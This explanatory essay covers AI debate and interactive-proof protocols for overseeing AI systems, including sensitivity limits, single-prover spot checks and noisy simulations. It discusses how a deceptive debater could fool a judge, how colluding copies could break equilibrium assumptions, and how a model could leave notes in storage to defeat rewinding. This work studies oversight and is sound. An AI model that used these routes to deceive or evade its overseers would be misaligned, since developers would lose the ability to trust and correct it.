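
Even an argument with plenty of independent evidence usually has a weak point. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) notes in a list of open problems that a debater may have to spell out what a question means before presenting any evidence, and a mistake there can ruin everything that follows. The theorems assume that everyone, including Bob, knows these unstable parts, which is unrealistic for debates in ordinary language. AISI expects accidental mistakes at these points to do less damage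 than deliberate ones. If so, a weaker form of stability might be enough to rule out deliberate deception, but nobody has yet defined it.

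## Where is the limit for debates that break a claim into parts?

Prover-estimator debate rewards honesty only when the argument is stable. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun, Chen and Brown-Cohen, October 2026) shows that better rules can't let Alice use more kinds of argument as long as the debaters and the judge can learn about human judgment only by asking for rulings. It gives a simpler protocol for the same stable arguments and proves that no other protocol can work with many fewer rulings. Both results use a quantity from query complexity, the study of how many pieces of an input an algorithm has to look up.

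### Sampling the evidence

Take again the claim that most of 99 published papers support some conclusion, and suppose that Alice names 66 that she says do. If the claim is false, she is wrong about at least 17 of them. Bob doesn't know which, but if he picks one of the 66 at random, he has at least a 17/66 chance of finding a mistake. With ten independent picks, he finds one about 95 percent of the time. To be certain that a majority of the papers support the conclusion, he would have to check 50 of them.

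If Alice names only 50 papers, his chance with one pick may be as low as 1 in 50, and sampling saves him almost no work.

### Fractional block sensitivity

Fractional block sensitivity extends this calculation to any aggregator. Let f be the aggregator and z the list of Alice's yes-or-no answers to the q subclaims. A set B of subclaims is a "sensitive block" if reversing her answers to exactly those subclaims changes the output of f. If Alice says that 66 papers agree, any 17 of those 66 papers form a smallest sensitive block, and there are no others of that size.

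One could measure sensitivity by counting how many sensitive blocks fit side by side without overlapping. Here the count is three, because three blocks use up 51 papers and the remaining 15 are too few for a fourth. The fractional version lets blocks overlap. It gives each block B a weight w_B and makes the total weight as large as possible, provided that the blocks containing any one subclaim have a combined weight of at most 1:

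fbs_z(f) = max Σ_B w_B, where w_B ≥ 0 for every sensitive block B, and Σ_{B∋i} w_B ≤ 1 for every subclaim i.

For the papers, every block of 17 from the 66 can have the same weight, chosen so that the weights of the blocks containing any given paper add up to 1. Adding these sums for all the papers gives 66. This total counts each block's weight 17 times, once for each paper in the block, so the block weights add up to 66/17, or about 3.9.

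A second linear program, the dual, shows that no other choice of weights does better. It puts a weight tᵢ on each subclaim and makes the total as small as possible, provided that every sensitive block contains a weight of at least 1:

fbs_z(f) = min Σᵢ tᵢ, where tᵢ ≥ 0 for every subclaim i, and Σ_{i∈B} tᵢ ≥ 1 for every sensitive block B.

Any permitted t limits any permitted w, because

Σ_B w_B ≤ Σ_B w_B · Σ_{i∈B} tᵢ = Σᵢ tᵢ · Σ_{B∋i} w_B ≤ Σᵢ tᵢ.

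The best values of the two are equal, by a general theorem about linear programs. In the example of the papers, t is 1/17 on each of the 66 and 0 on the rest. Every sensitive block contains at least 17 of the 66, so the condition holds, and the total is again 66/17. If 50 papers are said to agree, each of them is a sensitive block by itself and needs a weight of 1, so the total is 50.

Tal introduced the measure in 2013. Gilmer, Saks and Srinivasan (2013) introduced it independently in *Composition limits and separating examples for some Boolean function complexity measures*. Kulkarni and Tal (2013) explain in *On Fractional Block Sensitivity* that it equals, up to a constant factor, a quantity Aaronson had defined earlier. Aaronson imagined a checker with an untrusted description of an input. The checker must always accept if the description is right, and must reject at least half the time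 if the function has a different value on the real input than on the described one. The quantity is the number of lookups the checker needs on average. In a debate, Alice's answers are the untrusted description, and Bob is the checker.

The measure also matches the stability that prover-estimator debate requires. Brown-Cohen and colleagues show that a split is ρ-stable exactly when its fractional block sensitivity at the correct answers is at most ρ. The block weights describe how a dishonest Bob can spread his doubts over a true argument in prover-estimator debate, and how a dishonest Alice can spread her errors in the new protocol.

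### The protocol

The developer sets a limit ρ on sensitivity, and everyone agrees on the aggregator in advance.

1. Alice answers the question.
2. She splits it into q subclaims and answers each of them. The aggregator must turn these answers into the answer she has already given, or she loses.
3. Bob solves the dual program for her answers. If the sensitivity is above ρ, Alice loses.
4. Otherwise Bob picks one subclaim at random, choosing subclaim i with probability tᵢ/Σⱼ tⱼ. Alice must now defend her answer to it in the same way.
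5. After d splits, the judge rules on the one remaining subclaim. Alice wins if her answer agrees with the ruling.

Software can check Bob's objection in step 3, so he can't win by making one up. He has to list sensitive blocks and weights that add up to more than ρ, and he never needs more than q blocks. If Alice says that 50 papers agree, he lists those 50 papers and points out that each could reverse the result.

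With ρ = 4, Alice has to name at least 66 supporting papers. If the true number is 60, the sensitivity is 60/11, or about 5.5. Alice then loses if she reports the papers honestly, even though her conclusion is true, so she has to look for another argument. A developer who wants to accept the narrower majority can raise ρ, but this requires more debates.

The dual weights matter most when the subclaims are unequal. Suppose the 99 papers are relevant only if a certain definition fits the question, so the claim is true if the definition fits and most of the papers agree. One mistake about the definition ruins the argument, so the definition needs a weight of 1, while each of the 66 papers still needs only 1/17. Adding the definition therefore raises the total weight, ρ, by only 1, to about 4.9. Bob examines the definition in about one debate in five, compared with one in 67 if he chose uniformly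 among the definition and the 66 papers.

### Why Bob catches a wrong answer

The protocol catches a wrong answer with probability at least ρ^(−d), whatever Alice does. The proof follows her error down through the splits.

1. Suppose that Alice's answer to the current claim is wrong, and that her split has passed the checks in steps 2 and 3. Let B be the set of subclaims that she has answered wrongly.
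2. Correcting her answers in B makes all the answers right, so the aggregator then gives the true answer to the claim. With her own answers it gave the wrong one. B is therefore a sensitive block, and it can't be empty.
3. The dual weights in B add up to at least 1, and all the weights together add up to at most ρ. So Bob picks a subclaim from B with probability at least 1/ρ.
4. If he does, Alice is again defending a wrong answer, one level further down. After d splits, this has happened every time with probability at least 1/ρ^d, and the judge then rules against her.

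The argument holds even if Alice knows Bob's weights, because it covers every possible set of errors. It also doesn't assume that her errors are independent. If 20 of the papers used the same faulty dataset, all 20 would be in B.

For ρ = 4, q = 99 and d = 3, ρ^d is 64, while the full tree of subclaims has 99³ = 970,299 endings. An honest Alice never loses, so the developer can repeat the debate and reject her answer if she loses once. Repeating it 293 times catches a wrong answer with 99 percent probability. If only one ending in the full tree exposed Alice and Bob could only guess where it was, catching her with the same probability would take about 4.5 million debates. When the depth is log₂ n, where n is the length of the question, ρ^d is n² and the full tree has about n^6.6 endings.

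Rejecting Alice after one loss requires a judge who makes no mistakes. If the judge ruled wrongly in one debate out of a hundred, an honest Alice would lose at least one of 293 debates about 95 percent of the time.

### Advantages over prover-estimator debate

The new protocol's guarantee holds for each question separately. In prover-estimator debate, Alice can still profit from a false claim that looks as plausible as many true ones. In the new protocol, the false claim gets its own debate, where Alice must support it with a split that isn't too sensitive and Bob has his full chance of catching her.

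Honesty also becomes a dominant strategy. An honest Alice with a suitable argument wins with certainty against every Bob, and Bob's strategy no longer depends on hers. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* argues that this should make training much more stable, but includes no experiments. The term "dominant" is slightly loose for Bob, because in a single debate he does better to choose a paper he recognises as bad than to follow the weights. Following the weights guarantees that he wins almost surely over many repetitions, even if he can't recognise a bad paper.

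This also removes the assumption that Bob knows what Alice knows. He needs to understand how the conclusion depends on the subclaims, but he doesn't need to know which subclaims are true. For a majority vote, that takes very little computation. There are more than 10^15 ways to choose 17 papers from 66, but all 66 papers play the same role, so Bob can write down the weights without listing the blocks. The bound on his size in prover-estimator debate includes an enormous factor, which disappears here. An irregular aggregator with many subclaims could still give him a very large program to solve.

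Alice's task is about as hard as before. With q = 99 and d = 3, she has to answer 3 × 99 = 297 subclaims correctly in each debate.

### Why no protocol can do much better

The lower bound gives the judge a good deal of help. It treats an honest Bob and the judge as a single checker, who sees the whole tree of claims at once, may question Alice for as long as it likes, and may choose each ruling it asks for in light of the earlier ones. The only limit is that it may ask for at most m rulings. Suppose that every split in the tree has a fractional block sensitivity of at least ρ at the correct answers. Then a checker that is right with probability at least 1 − ε, however people would actually rule, needs

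m ≥ (1 − 2ε)ρ^d.

With ρ = 4, d = 3 and 99 percent reliability, that is at least 63 rulings, while the protocol uses 293.

The proof compares a world in which Alice's answer is right with one in which people would rule the opposite way on a few well-chosen questions, making her answer wrong. Alice says the same things in both worlds, so the checker can notice the difference only if it asks for one of the reversed rulings.

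For a single split, suppose we choose a sensitive block at random, with probabilities proportional to the weights w_B. The blocks containing any one subclaim have a combined weight of at most 1, and the total weight is at least ρ, so the chosen block contains that subclaim with probability at most 1/ρ. On average, at most 1/ρ of the checker's requests therefore fall in the chosen block, so there is at least one block that receives no more than this share. The second world reverses the answers in that block.

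When there are several splits, reversing those answers in the second world requires changing rulings further down. Below each subclaim in the chosen block, we choose another sensitive block in the same way, and repeat this down to the bottom level. Each level reduces the share of requests that fall on reversed rulings by at least a factor of ρ. With three levels of 66-to-33 majorities, only 17³ = 4,913 of the 66³ = 287,496 rulings that support Alice's answer need to be reversed. A checker that requests m rulings finds a reversed one with probability at most m/ρ^d. If it finds none, it behaves identically in both worlds, so it must be wrong in one of them.

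The bound holds for every tree of claims. The factor ρ^d predates this bound. Gilmer and colleagues showed how the measure multiplies when one function feeds into another, as happens when a debate splits a subclaim again. The simpler count of non-overlapping blocks doesn't multiply this way. For a six-variable function they discuss, due to Paterson, that count is 4, but when the function is nested inside itself k times, the count grows roughly like 4.5^k instead of 4^k.

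### What the lower bound assumes

The bound counts Bob's requests as well as the judge's, so it limits their combined work, not just the human judge's time. Doubly-efficient debate, in which Bob checks a fully written-out argument, needs only one human ruling for the same tree, but Bob may have to work through all 970,299 endings. If he can predict human rulings accurately, he could combine the two methods by sampling a few hundred debates, predicting the ruling in each, and calling in the judge only for one he expects to win.

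The proof also assumes that the questions at the bottom of the tree are all different. If a claim depends on 99 copies of the same subclaim, one ruling settles it, although its sensitivity would appear to be 99 if we looked only at the aggregator. Real arguments fall between these extremes, since several papers may depend on one measurement that a judge could check once.

The most important assumption is that human judgment is a black box, so the only way to learn anything about a ruling is to ask for it. This excludes shortcuts that use connections between rulings. In the debate about whether N is prime, each of the roughly 1,024 splits has ρ = 2, so the bound requires on the order of 2^1024 lookups if a black box answers "does this number divide N?" A primality test avoids all of these lookups because it uses the rules of arithmetic that connect their answers.

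### Fragile and tolerant arguments

The sensitivity of an argument depends on both the aggregator and the answers Alice gives. For 99 subclaims:

| The claim is true if | Alice says that | Wrong answers needed to reverse it | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
| all are true | all are true | 1 | 99 |
| all are true | one particular subclaim is false | 1, that subclaim | 1 |
| most are true | 50 are true | 1 | 50 |
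| most are true | 66 are true | 17 | 3.9 |
| at least one is true | 66 are true | 66 | 1 |

The fragile arguments are long chains in which every step must hold. The standard example is an informal mathematical proof, and another is a claim that a large program contains no bugs. For these, the new protocol saves no more work than prover-estimator debate did. Such a chain is easy to attack, however, as the second row shows. If Alice says that the proof fails and can name the bad step, her argument has ρ = 1, since her conclusion depends only on that step.

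Debates can handle short chains in which every step must hold. In common-law countries, a claim for negligence requires a duty of care, a breach of it, causation and damage. All four must hold, so ρ = 4, about the same as for the two-thirds majority of 99 papers. An argument can also combine different kinds of split, and their sensitivities multiply. If a conclusion needs five premises, and two further levels of 66-to-33 majorities support each premise, ρ is 5 × 3.9 × 3.9, or about 75, compared with 49,005 endings. Barnes had written in a comment on the post by Brown-Cohen and Irving that any argument in which all the steps must be correct was "out". That was right under the first definition of stability, which required ρ to be below 1. The definition now allows such arguments, but ρ grows with every step added.

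*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* defends the restriction by arguing that we should distrust an argument that depends on fuzzy human judgments and collapses if any of them is wrong. This is convincing when the judgments are noisy. If people judge each of 99 steps correctly with 99 percent probability, and their mistakes are independent, they get all 99 right only 37 percent of the time, even when nobody is trying to deceive them. The defense is less convincing for a careful proof, where a competent reader can judge each step with near certainty and the only difficulty is the number of steps.

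### Possible ways past the limit

The lower bound assumes that Bob starts out knowing nothing about the rulings. Real debaters have some idea where an argument is weak, and the theorem doesn't cover protocols that use this knowledge. If Bob can always recognise the false subclaim, he needs only one debate under the original 2018 rules, however fragile the argument is. In an obfuscated argument, he knows nothing useful and the limit applies in full. Barnes's proposal to accept delicate arguments when the debaters could quickly find a flaw is meant for the cases in between. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* also suggests that Bob might exploit the limits on Alice's computing power, since the theorem lets her use any strategy. Nobody has yet turned either idea into a protocol with a proof.

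Another possibility is to use the structure of human judgment instead of treating it as a black box. The classical theorems about interactive proofs are powerful largely because they use the code of the computation being checked. Nobody can read the code of human judgment, but weaker kinds of structure might help. For example, a person who finds one contract clause ambiguous will probably say the same about a similar clause. The lower bound doesn't cover oracles with a particular algebraic structure, and Chen, Kalai and Xi prove results for these in *How to Avoid Debate* (2026), but human judgment is unlikely to have that structure.

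Software can already check each step of a mathematical proof written in a formal language such as Lean. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that the relevant questions might divide into those that depend on exact reasoning, such as proofs, and those that rest on noisy evidence, such as most empirical science. A protocol could then require Alice to prove every mathematical subclaim in Lean and use debate for the rest. A proof of 10,000 steps would no longer need a split with ρ = 10,000, because the software would check every step without human rulings.

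Someone would still have to judge whether the formal statement in Lean means the same as the original claim. This is a fragile step, like the definition in the earlier example, and it adds about 1 to ρ for each formal statement the conclusion depends on. The proposal doesn't help with long arguments whose steps require human judgment, such as an informal argument that a complicated plan is safe because nothing can go wrong at any stage. For those, Alice has to find independent support for the conclusion, or the debaters have to know something about where the argument might fail.

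## When would one AI system be enough?

In the sampling protocol for stable arguments, Bob only calculates weights and picks a subclaim at random. When the weights are easy to calculate, trusted software could do this instead and catch a wrong answer just as often, so Alice and the judge are enough. Theorists have studied interactive proofs, in which a judge questions a single prover, since the 1980s. If every step of a computation is open to inspection, one prover can settle as much as two debaters.

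### Random numbers in place of Bob

IP is the class of questions that a polynomial-time judge can settle by questioning one untrusted prover with unlimited computing power. Shamir proved in 1992 that IP equals PSPACE. His proof turns the question into arithmetic so that an error in one place shows up nearly everywhere.

To illustrate the main idea, suppose two switches, x and y, can each be 0 or 1. Alice claims that all four settings make "x or y" true, but only three do. The judge replaces "x or y" with the polynomial x + y − xy, which has the same value at all four settings but is also defined when x and y are other numbers. All arithmetic is modulo 101.

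1. The judge asks Alice for a formula that gives, for each x, the sum of the polynomial over y = 0 and y = 1. The true formula is x + 1, and its values at x = 0 and x = 1 add up to 3. To defend a total of 4, Alice needs a different straight line, so she says that the sum is always 2.
2. The judge picks a random x, say 37. Alice's formula gives 2 there, while the true one gives 38. Two different lines meet in at most one point, so she had at most a 1 in 101 chance that the judge would pick a number where her formula was right.
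3. Alice must now defend the sum of 2 for x = 37. She gives a formula for how the polynomial depends on y, and it has to be false again.
4. The judge picks a random y, say 50, works out that 37 + 50 − 37 × 50 is 55 modulo 101, and compares this with Alice's formula.

The chance that the judge misses her lie is at most 2 in 101. A larger modulus makes that chance negligible. With 100 switches, there are about 10^30 settings but only 100 rounds. In the halving debate about primes, the judge needed Bob because random choices would almost never have found a single hidden error. Here the judge can choose points at random, because a false polynomial differs from the true one almost everywhere. Shamir's full proof adds steps to handle the alternating quantifiers of PSPACE.

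### Where a black box breaks the proof

In the last step, the judge needed the polynomial's value at x = 37 and y = 50, which is easy to calculate from the formula. Suppose instead that each setting of the switches labels one of the four clauses of a short contract, and Alice claims to know how many of them a lawyer would call unfair. The lawyer can rule on clause (1, 0) but can't give the judge a value at (37, 50), because no clause has that label.

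*Affine Relativization* explains that a theorem relativizes if it stays true when every computer it mentions can also query an arbitrary oracle. The PSPACE theorem for debate relativizes, because repeatedly halving the computation leaves a single step, and if that step is a query, the judge can make it. IP = PSPACE does not relativize. Brown-Cohen and colleagues pointed out in 2023 that IP = PSPACE and the PCP theorem are both false for computations that can query a black-box oracle. In a 2025 post quoted in *How to Avoid Debate*, AISI's alignment team concluded that a result about interactive proofs must relativize to be relevant to AI safety, because nobody has a formula for human judgment.

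Barbara, Chiesa and Guan (2025), in *Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM do not Exist*, proved that a single prover sometimes cannot save the judge a substantial share of the queries, even on questions that fast algorithms can answer. Their hard case resembles the odd-or-even question about the 1,000-clause contract. Suppose the judge questions Alice and asks people for 100 rulings.

- In one world the number is odd, and an honest Alice convinces the judge of this.
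- In a second world, people would rule the other way on one clause, chosen at random, so the number is even. A dishonest Alice pretends that the ruling on that clause is unchanged. She sends exactly the messages that the honest Alice would send in the first world.
- With 90 percent probability the judge does not ask about that clause. It then sees the same things in both worlds and accepts the false answer as readily as the true one.

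If an honest Alice must succeed at least two thirds of the time and a liar may succeed at most one third of the time, the judge needs at least 500 rulings. Longer conversations do not help. Cryptography does not help either, because the liar does hardly more work than an honest prover, so a limit on computing power would not stop her. Barbara and colleagues prove a similar limit for witnesses. They show that for some questions Alice's messages must be roughly as long as the witness, even if the judge can ask for many rulings. This means that Alice cannot always replace a plan with a short proof that a good one exists.

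Doubly-efficient debate settles the same question with one or two rulings.

### Spot checks on robust computations

The odd-or-even question is hard because changing any single ruling can reverse the answer. *How to Avoid Debate* gives single-prover protocols for computations that tolerate some errors. A computation is ε-robust if its output stays the same whenever at most a fraction ε of the oracle's answers are wrong. If 66 of 99 papers support a claim, the majority survives any 16 errors, so ε is 16/99, or about 0.16. For a single split, an ε-robust computation has fractional block sensitivity of at most 1/ε, so ε-robustness is a special case of low fractional block sensitivity.

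The fastest of these protocols for robust computations uses cryptography.

1. Alice runs the computation and records every question to the oracle with its answer. She sends the judge a short fingerprint of this list, which prevents her from changing an entry later.
2. She proves that she has a list with this fingerprint and that the computation gives her answer when it uses the recorded rulings. Classical techniques work here, because the recorded rulings replace the oracle and leave a computation without a black box.
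3. The judge picks 2/ε entries at random. Alice reveals them, and the judge puts the same questions to the real oracle.

If Alice's answer is wrong, more than a fraction ε of her recorded rulings must be wrong. The probability that the sample misses all of them is at most 1/e², or about 14 percent, and repetition reduces it further. For a computation with a million rulings that tolerates errors in 1 percent of them, one run requires checking only 200. The judge's running time grows with the length of the question and with 1/ε, but barely with the length of the computation.

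A version without cryptography works even if a dishonest AI system has unlimited computing power, but the judge needs more time. That time includes a term εℓD, where ℓ is the number of rulings in the computation and D is the depth of its circuit. With a million rulings, ε at 1 percent and a depth of 100, this term is a million steps, before constant and logarithmic factors.

The number of rulings also grows if later questions depend on earlier answers, because Alice could record a correct answer to the wrong question. If the program queries clause 40 only because of the ruling on clause 12, the judge must also check that clause 40 was the right one to query. With d layers of such dependence, the judge needs on the order of d/ε rulings, again ignoring logarithmic factors.

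*How to Avoid Debate* suggests that developers could make many tasks robust through redundancy, for example by asking several people and taking the majority answer. This protects against careless rulings, but it doesn't make a fragile question robust. If five people rule on each of the 1,000 clauses, three changed rulings out of 5,000 can still reverse the result. The computation therefore tolerates only two errors, so ε is 2/5,000, or 0.0004, and the spot check would take 5,000 rulings. Robustness has to come from the argument, as it does when many papers support the same conclusion.

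The judge can check a fragile computation with only one query if the oracle is a polynomial of low degree. Alice commits to one polynomial that passes through all her questions and another that passes through all the answers. The judge picks a random point, queries the oracle on the first polynomial's value there, and compares the result with the second polynomial's value. People cannot answer such a query, for the same reason that the lawyer cannot rule on clause (37, 50). A database is a more promising oracle, since any table of values can be extended to a low-degree polynomial. But the value of the standard extension at a random point is a weighted sum of all the entries, so someone the judge trusts may have to read the entire database to answer that one query.

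### Rewinding the model

A developer can save a model's state, ask the model a question, and then restore the saved state. Guan and colleagues use this in place of the cryptographic fingerprint. Alice prepares her list of rulings and a record of the computation, both in an error-correcting code, but does not send them. The judge then saves her state and restores it before every request for an entry. Alice never learns what else the judge has asked, so she cannot adapt her answers, and they are as fixed as if she had sent the whole list. Cross-examination binds Alice in a similar way, except that Bob chooses the questions instead of the judge choosing them at random.

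The judge still needs on the order of 1/ε rulings. After it reads the description of the computation once, its running time depends mainly on 1/ε and the lengths of the question and answer. Alice's work grows only in proportion to the computation, and soundness holds against a liar with unlimited computing power. Without cryptography, the protocol also doesn't depend on unproven assumptions, which Guan and colleagues note are under growing scrutiny from AI. They cite an algorithm that relies on the October results against the Exponential Time Hypothesis to solve the problem behind elliptic-curve cryptography in less than exponential time.

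They tested their protocol on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images. Their oracle was the judge from the 2018 debate experiment, a small classifier that sees six pixels of an image and guesses the digit. It is right for 59.4 percent of random six-pixel views. The computation queried it on many random views of one image and took a majority vote on whether the image showed a given digit. The chance of accepting a false result was below one in a trillion. The table gives medians over up to 50 images.

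| Views in the computation | Queries by the judge | Judge's time compared with recomputing |
|---|---|---|
| 2^8 (256) | 76 | 6,976 times |
| 2^20 (about 1 million) | 76 | 4.0 times |
| 2^22 (about 4 million) | 76 | 1.2 times |
| 2^24 (about 17 million) | 78 | 0.39 times |
| 2^26 (about 67 million) | 80 | 0.12 times |

The judge's queries barely increase with size because the robustness barely changes. The median ε was between 0.30 and 0.32 at every size. Checking became faster than recomputing at about seven million views. That threshold is so high because each query was a lookup in a table of precomputed answers, which takes less than a nanosecond. If a person had to give each ruling, the protocol would start to save human work somewhere above 80 rulings. At the larger sizes, this saving required Alice to do about 60 times the work of the plain computation.

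The experiment did not need Alice. Guan and colleagues acknowledge that a judge could have estimated the majority vote without help by sampling about as many views. A prover becomes useful when the program does more than count the answers, or when it uses them to choose its next questions.

They could also calculate ε exactly because they had every answer. A judge who lacks the answers has to assume the computation is as robust as promised, and can accept a false result if it isn't. The sampling debate avoids this problem by rejecting Alice if her claimed answers are too sensitive.

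The protocol does not count the work of saving and restoring a model when the judge rewinds it, although in practice each restore copies the model's state. Soundness fails if Alice can leave notes in storage that the judge does not rewind, which could be a problem for models that work with files and other software.

### Does debate assume a truthful debater?

*How to Avoid Debate* criticises debate for assuming that the two models have equal abilities and that one of them is truthful. Guan and colleagues add that oversight matters most when we do not know whether we can trust any model. Debate theorists, however, expect the game to produce honesty, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose using self-play to train both models to win it.

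The critics are right that completeness and soundness guarantee nothing when both debaters lie. But if both debaters only want to win, these properties make the judge as reliable at any equilibrium as it is with an honest debater, even if neither debater follows the honest strategy. Suppose the correct answer is "no" and the debaters have reached an equilibrium. Bob could switch to the honest strategy and win with probability at least 1 − s, where s is the soundness threshold. Since he has no incentive to switch, he must already be winning at least that often. The same reasoning applies to Alice when the answer is "yes".

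Debate therefore requires the assumption that training comes close to an equilibrium, but not that a debater is truthful. The theorem for prover-estimator debate states this assumption about training explicitly. Guan and Hou's small training experiment did not reach the honest equilibrium. Two copies of a model would also violate the assumption if both cared more about a false answer than about winning, and they could violate it after training, when no human rater is involved.

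A single-prover proof does not depend on Alice's goals or on how her training went. She can make a true claim fail by refusing to cooperate, but a false claim will pass only by luck. This is an advantage for a developer who suspects that a model is deceptive, provided that the computation is robust and the judge controls the machine.

The objection about equal abilities is weaker, because in doubly-efficient debate an honest debater with limited computing power can beat an opponent with unlimited computing power. The objection applies better to prover-estimator debate, where Bob may lose if he lacks Alice's knowledge.

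### What the second debater adds

The difference between one system and two appears only when the computation includes a black box. The table assumes a polynomial-time judge and provers with unlimited computing power, and its last column refers to an oracle with random answers.

| Who argues | No black box | With a black box |
|---|---|---|
| One prover | PSPACE | less than PSPACE |
| One prover whom the judge can rewind | NEXP | less than NEXP |
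| Alice and Bob | PSPACE | PSPACE |
| Alice and Bob, with cross-examination | NEXP | NEXP |

Rewinding raises one prover to NEXP because, as Guan and colleagues show, it is as powerful as questioning several provers who cannot communicate.

Bob helps when Alice claims that something does not exist. Suppose Alice says that a company's rule for approving expenses has no loophole, meaning that no request of up to 100 characters that satisfies the rule would look fraudulent to a reviewer. If there is such a request, Bob states it, and the judge asks a reviewer about it. A judge alone with Alice could try random requests for years without finding it, and Alice has no general way to prove that no such request exists. She could prove this with polynomials if the reviewer's judgment were a known formula. A real Bob might also fail to find the loophole.

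When the debaters have limited computing power and the program runs in polynomial time, Bob reduces the number of human rulings needed. Doubly-efficient debate needs a fixed number of rulings for any such program, provided Bob has checked every step. A single prover needs on the order of 1/ε rulings for a robust program with no dependent questions, and may need half of all the rulings for a fragile one. So a second system is most useful for long arguments in which every step must hold and only people can judge the steps.

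The impossibility results concern oracles that answer at random, and human judgment is more regular. *How to Avoid Debate* leaves open whether one prover could do more with an oracle that a simple machine-learning model can learn. It also leaves open how to check a task when nobody can write the program for it, since its protocols only verify that Alice correctly ran a program the judge already has.

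## Can debate settle questions about chance and noisy simulations?

The halving debate works for a simulation only if each state fully determines the next. If the steps are random, Alice can choose the noise herself. Irving and colleagues pointed out in 2018 that she can then reach an absurd result through steps that are each plausible.

Suppose the simulation is ten flips of a fair coin, and the question is whether at least nine come up heads. This happens in only 11 of the 1,024 possible sequences, or about 1 percent. Alice answers yes and reports ten heads in a row. Bob can challenge either half, but five heads in a row is possible, and so is heads on the single flip where the debate ends. The judge confirms that a fair coin can land heads and rules for Alice. Bob gains nothing by objecting that ten heads has a probability of 1 in 1,024, because every other sequence of ten flips has the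 same probability. Alice was wrong to pick the sequence instead of letting a coin decide it.

Ten heads looks suspicious, but in a chaotic system such as the weather, Alice can get the result she wants from noise that looks ordinary, because small differences grow quickly. If differences double at every step, a change of one part in a billion grows as large as the state itself in 30 steps. To report a storm, she only has to find the right tiny fluctuations near the start, and she can sample the rest of the noise honestly.

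### The early remedies

Simulation software usually generates its noise from a seed, a starting number that determines all the "random" values. If the question includes the seed, the simulation is deterministic and halving works again, so noise doesn't contradict the PSPACE theorem. But Irving and colleagues thought realistic debaters probably could not learn to play this version, especially in a chaotic environment. A model may predict typical June weather well but be unable to predict what seed 7,302 produces without running every step exactly.

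Doubly-efficient debate, where the debaters do run the program, weakens that objection for programs short enough to run. But a debate about one seed reveals little about the others, and some seeds do produce ten heads. Human rulings also have no seed. If seven lawyers in ten would call a clause fair, nothing in the question determines which lawyer answers.

Another remedy is for Bob to point to a statistic that drifts implausibly. In 1,000 fair flips, the number of heads typically differs from 500 by about 16, so a report of 600 heads would expose Alice's cheating. But she can avoid this by running the simulation many times and reporting the run she likes. If one run in a thousand contains a storm, she needs about a thousand runs to get one. The run she reports comes from real random noise, so it will pass almost any test that doesn't check for storms. Irving and colleagues did not believe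 that a statistic exposing such cheating exists in general.

Bob could instead answer Alice's run with an equally plausible one that ends differently, which shows the judge that a single run does not settle the question. But a dishonest Bob can do the same when Alice's run is typical, by searching for the one run in a thousand that contradicts it. The judge sees two plausible runs in both cases. Irving and colleagues left this problem open.

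### Letting neither debater choose the noise

In their 2023 paper on doubly-efficient debate, Brown-Cohen and colleagues handle chance in many programs by making Alice commit to probabilities instead of outcomes. A program M consults an oracle that answers at random, and M outputs "yes" either more than two thirds of the time or less than one third of the time. Alice claims that M usually outputs "yes". The debate goes through a full run of M one bit at a time.

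1. Alice states the probability that the next bit is 1, given the run so far.
2. Each debater supplies a number between 0 and 1 without knowing the other's. Adding the two and dropping any whole part gives the draw.
3. The bit is 1 if the draw is no larger than Alice's probability, and 0 otherwise.
4. Bob may stop the debate and dispute the probability. The judge then repeats that one step many times, for example by putting the same question to many people. Alice wins if her probability is close enough to the observed share, and Bob wins if it isn't.
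5. If Bob never objects, the last bit of the run decides the debate.

If Alice supplies 0.83 and Bob 0.41, the sum is 1.24 and the draw is its fractional part, 0.24. With a stated probability of 0.7, the bit is 1 because the draw is below 0.7. The draw is uniformly random as long as one debater is honest and picks at random, whatever the other does. The protocol keeps the numbers secret through cross-examination, taking each number from a separate copy of a debater that has not seen the other number.

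In the coin example, Alice can now cheat only by misstating the probabilities. If she gives heads a probability of 0.6 on every flip, ten heads in a row comes up in only about 6 in 1,000 debates, and Bob can object at the first flip. His objection no longer depends on how the coin landed, because 0.6 is wrong either way.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues apply the protocol to a review of studies on caffeine and learning in college students. Alice's instructions are to leave out studies with clear methodological flaws. She leaves one out and says that three quarters of raters would see such a flaw in it. If Bob disputes this, the judge asks raters about that study, and Alice wins if about three quarters of them see one.

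### When small errors stay small

The judge can measure a probability only approximately, so Alice can misstate each one a little. In a long run these small errors might add up to a wrong answer. The theorem therefore requires M to be "K-Lipschitz", a condition that limits how much they can matter. Let O be the real oracle and O′ any other. For every question x,

|Pr[M^O(x) = 1] − Pr[M^O′(x) = 1]| ≤ K · max_z |Pr[O(z) = 1] − Pr[O′(z) = 1]|.

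Here z ranges over all possible queries. If each answer's probability changes by at most one percentage point, the probability that M outputs "yes" changes by at most K points.

For a program that takes T steps and asks queries of length l, the costs are as follows:

- Each honest debater takes on the order of K²T log T steps.
- The judge takes on the order of K² + l log T steps.
- The judge asks for on the order of K² rulings.

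The side with the right answer wins at least three debates in five. It doesn't win every debate because even a perfectly fair run of M may give the wrong output up to a third of the time. A majority vote over about 130 debates raises the reliability to 99 percent.

Every program with T steps satisfies the condition for some K of order T, but then the judge might need T² rulings, far more than M uses. The protocol saves rulings only if K grows more slowly than √T, and ideally K stays constant as T grows.

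| The program says "yes" if | K | Rulings as T grows |
|---|---|---|
| the last of T simulated days is wet | 2 | stay constant |
| most of T people agree, where two thirds of all people would | 6 | stay constant |
| most of T people agree, where barely half of all people would | order √T | grow like T |
| all T parts of a machine work, where each is almost certain to | about T | grow like T² |

For the first row, suppose that the probability of a wet day is 0.9 after a wet day and 0.4 after a dry one. In the long run, 80 percent of days are wet. If Alice misstates today's probability of a wet day by one percentage point, half of that error carries over to tomorrow, a quarter to the day after, and so on. Even if she makes a new one-point error every day, the accumulated error in any day's probability never exceeds two points, however long the simulation runs.

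Errors don't fade this way in the machine in the last row. If it has 1,000 parts and each is certain to work, the machine is certain to work too. If each part works with probability 99.9 percent, the machine works only 37 percent of the time, so an error of 0.1 percentage points in each part's probability becomes an error of 63 points in the machine's.

A chaotic simulation can satisfy the condition with a small K, because the condition concerns only the share of runs in which a given day is wet. A tiny disturbance can completely change which days are wet in a single run without changing that share.

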